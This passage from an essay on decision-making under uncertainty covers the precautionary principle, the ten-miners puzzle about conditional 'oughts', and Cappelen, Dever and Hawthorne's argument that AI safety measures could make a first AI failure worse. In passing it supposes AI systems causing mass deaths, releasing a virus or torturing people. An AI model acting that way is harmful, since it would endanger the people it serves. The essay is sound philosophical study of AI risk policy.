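This distinction also bears on Kaplan and Garrick's answer to a critic of nuclear power. The critic distrusted every risk analysis of reactors because the worst accident might be one nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that any alternative to reactors could also have consequences nobody had thought of, so this is no reason to prefer the alternative. Their reply works if we know about equally little about both options, as we do with the bridge. Our ignorance is unequal in the earthworm case, and it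 seems unequal for superintelligence too, since nobody has ever lived with one.

Kaplan and Garrick also suggested adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability, a practice that TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* describes as common. The estimate can always draw on the fact that none of these scenarios has happened yet. This evidence grows with every year that reactors operate safely, but it is very weak for superintelligence, which has no operating record.

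The philosopher Gregor Betz describes a dilemma about which scenarios to count as possible when making predictions without probabilities. Counting only those shown to be compatible with what we know may leave out real dangers, but counting every scenario that nobody has ruled out may include some that can't happen. Betz recommends reporting the scenarios shown to be possible separately from those that merely haven't been ruled out. A decision-maker looking for the action with the least bad worst case then has two worst cases to consider for each action, and they may favour different choices.

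Engineers distinguish between worst-case and worst credible accidents. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines the worst-case accident as the most harmful one that is physically possible, however unlikely, and the worst credible accident as the most harmful one that people can reasonably believe in. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over whether extinction is credible in this sense. Showing that an extinction scenario is consistent doesn't show that it is credible.

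Precaution doesn't always favour one policy. Suppose a government forbids anything that might lead to human extinction. Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically that an AI system's goals are safe before they launch it, which Barrett and Baum consider in the spirit of the precautionary principle. This would probably delay the launch. But Barrett and Baum also cite researchers who think a later takeoff would be faster, because better hardware would be available, and people would have less chance to intervene. Since launching without a proof and waiting for one might both lead to extinction, the government's rule forbids both.

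The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. A rule against taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. A defender can reasonably reply that the government should compare the two dangers, but this requires some judgment about which is more likely or more serious. The judgment can be rough. If time to prove that the goals are safe seems much more valuable than a slower takeoff, the government has a reason to wait even if it can't put a number on either.

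### Ten miners

When people can't tell which of two situations they are in, they often work out what to do in each. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and we don't know which. Flood water is coming, and we have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If we block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns only the lowest miner.

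| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 saved | 0 saved |
| Block B | 0 saved | 10 saved |
| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

We ought to block neither shaft. If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one of them costs five lives on average, and blocking neither costs one. Blocking A would save more lives on average only if we were more than 90 percent sure that the miners were there. But the following argument also seems convincing:

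1. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.
4. Therefore, either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

Philosophers disagree about where the mistake is. An objectivist says we ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, including those we don't know. On this view the argument is sound, and it is false that we ought to block neither shaft. But we can't act on facts we don't know. Blocking neither shaft is clearly the right choice, even though we can be certain that it isn't the best action given all the facts.

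A subjectivist says that what we ought to do depends on what we know, so at least one of the first two premises is false. If the miners are in A but we don't know it, we ought not to block A. This resembles Kaplan and Garrick's view that risk depends on the observer. They describe a case in which somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach in, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that subjectivism can't make sense of advice. If someone who knows where the miners are tells us, "No, you ought to block A", they are disagreeing with us, not describing what we know.

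Perhaps the argument and our decision to block neither shaft use different senses of "ought", one objective and the other subjective. But then the adviser would no longer be contradicting us. Two senses would also not be enough, because an adviser might know more than we do about how the water will flow but still not know where the miners are.

Another suggestion is that "ought" applies to the whole conditional. The first premise would then mean that we ought to make it true that, if the miners are in A, we block A. The conclusion no longer follows, but Kolodny and MacFarlane show that the puzzle returns in a slightly expanded version of the argument.

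They conclude that modus ponens is invalid for conditionals like these. On their account, the first premise is true because it passes a version of the Ramsey test: once we add "the miners are in A" to our information, we ought to block A. But the miners can be in A without our knowing it, so it doesn't follow from their being in A that we ought to block A now. Modus ponens remains safe if we know that the antecedent is true, or if the consequent doesn't depend on what we know. For example, suppose the miners have a jackhammer if they are in A and a blowtorch if they are in B. Since they are in A or B, we can infer that they have a jackhammer or a blowtorch.

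Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, thinks we can keep modus ponens. He considers a shorter argument: it isn't true that we ought to block A; if the miners are in A, we ought to block A; so they are not in A. This is obviously wrong, since we can't locate the miners by thinking about our duties. According to Willer, the mistake is assuming that the first premise stays true when we suppose the miners are in A. The supposition changes the information we are reasoning from, so adding a premise can overturn a conclusion we had already reached.

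*What we know and what to do* (Charlow 2013) argues that rejecting modus ponens solves only one version of the puzzle and misses the main issue. Rossi and Sprenger (2025) address the puzzle with a logic that has a third value besides true and false. We can make the decision without choosing between these theories, by comparing all three actions using what we know.

### If superintelligence is near

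People reason in the same way about AI. If superintelligence is near, they say, we should put everything into making today's kinds of systems safe, and if it is far off, we should put everything into basic theory and training new researchers. Suppose that the choice affects humanity's chance of survival as follows, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Superintelligence is near | Superintelligence is far off |
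|---|---|---|
| Everything into today's systems | 80% | 30% |
| Everything into theory and training | 20% | 90% |
| Divide the money | 65% | 75% |

Both conditionals are true, but if superintelligence is equally likely to be near or far, each of the first two plans gives a 55 percent chance of survival, while dividing the money gives 70 percent. Dividing it is the best plan whenever the chance that superintelligence is near is between 25 and 75 percent, even though one of the other plans would be better if we knew whether it was near or far.

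On both conditionals, we should also put all the money into one plan, since that is the best choice whether superintelligence is near or far off. We still shouldn't do it, just as we shouldn't block one of the shafts, because the best plan is different in each case. And as with the shorter argument about the miners, someone who rightly divides the money can't conclude that superintelligence isn't near just because we would otherwise have to put everything into today's systems.

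The conditionals are useful if we can find out more before we choose. Someone who knew in advance which case was true could follow the right conditional and would have an average survival chance of 85 percent. If the two cases are equally likely, knowing which is true raises the chance of survival by up to 15 percentage points. We can also use the conditionals to decide how to change the plan if superintelligence turns out to be nearer than we thought.

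Reasoning by cases works when one plan is best in every case and our choice doesn't affect which case we end up in. A plan might raise the chance of survival by five percentage points whether superintelligence is near or far off, but also make it much more likely to be near. If the near case is much more dangerous, the plan could lower the overall chance of survival.

### Could safety work make the disaster worse?

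Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work could have a harmful side effect of this kind. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be better not to give it to her. They make a parallel argument about AI:

- **Certain Failure:** We are sure that a safety failure will occur.
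- **Getting Worse:** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** We expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- **Common Decency:** If we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

The Comparison premise implies that providing safety measures raises the power we expect AI to have when it first fails. Getting Worse implies that we should then expect a worse world, and Common Decency leads to the conclusion that we shouldn't provide the measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a sterile scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

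This derivation never uses Certain Failure, whose role is to make Getting Worse plausible. If AI may never fail, its power "when it first fails" is a poor guide to how things will go. Suppose that without safety measures, a first failure would be certain and would kill 100,000 people. With them, it would kill a million people but would have only a 5 percent chance of ever happening. The measures make the first failure ten times as deadly, but they reduce expected deaths from 100,000 to 50,000.

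Optimists can therefore reject the argument by claiming that safety measures might prevent failure altogether. In this example, though, the measures save lives on average only if the chance of preventing failure is above 90 percent, and the more dangerous AI becomes in the meantime, the higher that threshold. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can ever be that reliable, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires very precise control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI systems helped with safety, their ability to do harm might at times exceed their ability to prevent it.

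These are good reasons to expect imperfect safety, but imperfect safety doesn't guarantee failure. If the chance of failure stays at 1 percent a year, failure is almost certain eventually. But if the chance is 10 percent in the first year and halves every year, there is an 81 percent chance that failure never happens, even though no year is perfectly safe. Certain Failure therefore requires the claim that the risk won't fall fast enough.

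Getting Worse can also be false when failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. The example contradicts Getting Worse, because the first disaster is worse but the overall outcome is better. Cappelen and colleagues treat it as an objection to Comparison, but saving the village makes the first attack worse, as Comparison would lead us to expect.

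Cappelen and Hawthorne answer that the later disasters may not be certain, and that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety measures might also attract investment in AI and make the final disaster come sooner. Both effects are possible, but the argument now depends on how much people learn from small disasters. In *AI Survival Stories*, they doubted that small accidents would persuade the world to ban dangerous AI. That doubt is consistent with their answer, since a town can protect itself without a worldwide ban, but it weakens the case for letting small accidents happen.

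The definition of "failure" matters too. Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining it as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. This makes Certain Failure easier to believe than if failure meant extinction, but humanity could survive many such events, so the first one is a poor measure of the total harm. If failure means extinction, there can be only one, but Certain Failure becomes much harder to accept, and they think it implausible that we could be completely sure of an AI Armageddon. It is also unclear why a later extinction would be worse than an earlier one. They reply that death may not be the worst outcome, because a more powerful AI might torture people forever instead of killing them.

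Another way to reject Getting Worse is to argue that we can reduce the damage from a later failure. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them on the way down, so a fall from higher up might do less damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, and they don't object to measures such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release. But they warn that measures meant only to limit damage can also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before AI fails. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If failure is instead equally likely in year two or year eight, the average date is the same, but the average damage is 34 units.

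Someone who accepts all four premises can support restricting or stopping AI development instead of continuing it with or without safety measures. If we are sure that a climber will fall, the best thing to do when she is four feet up is to get her down. Cappelen and colleagues include hardware restrictions and a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.
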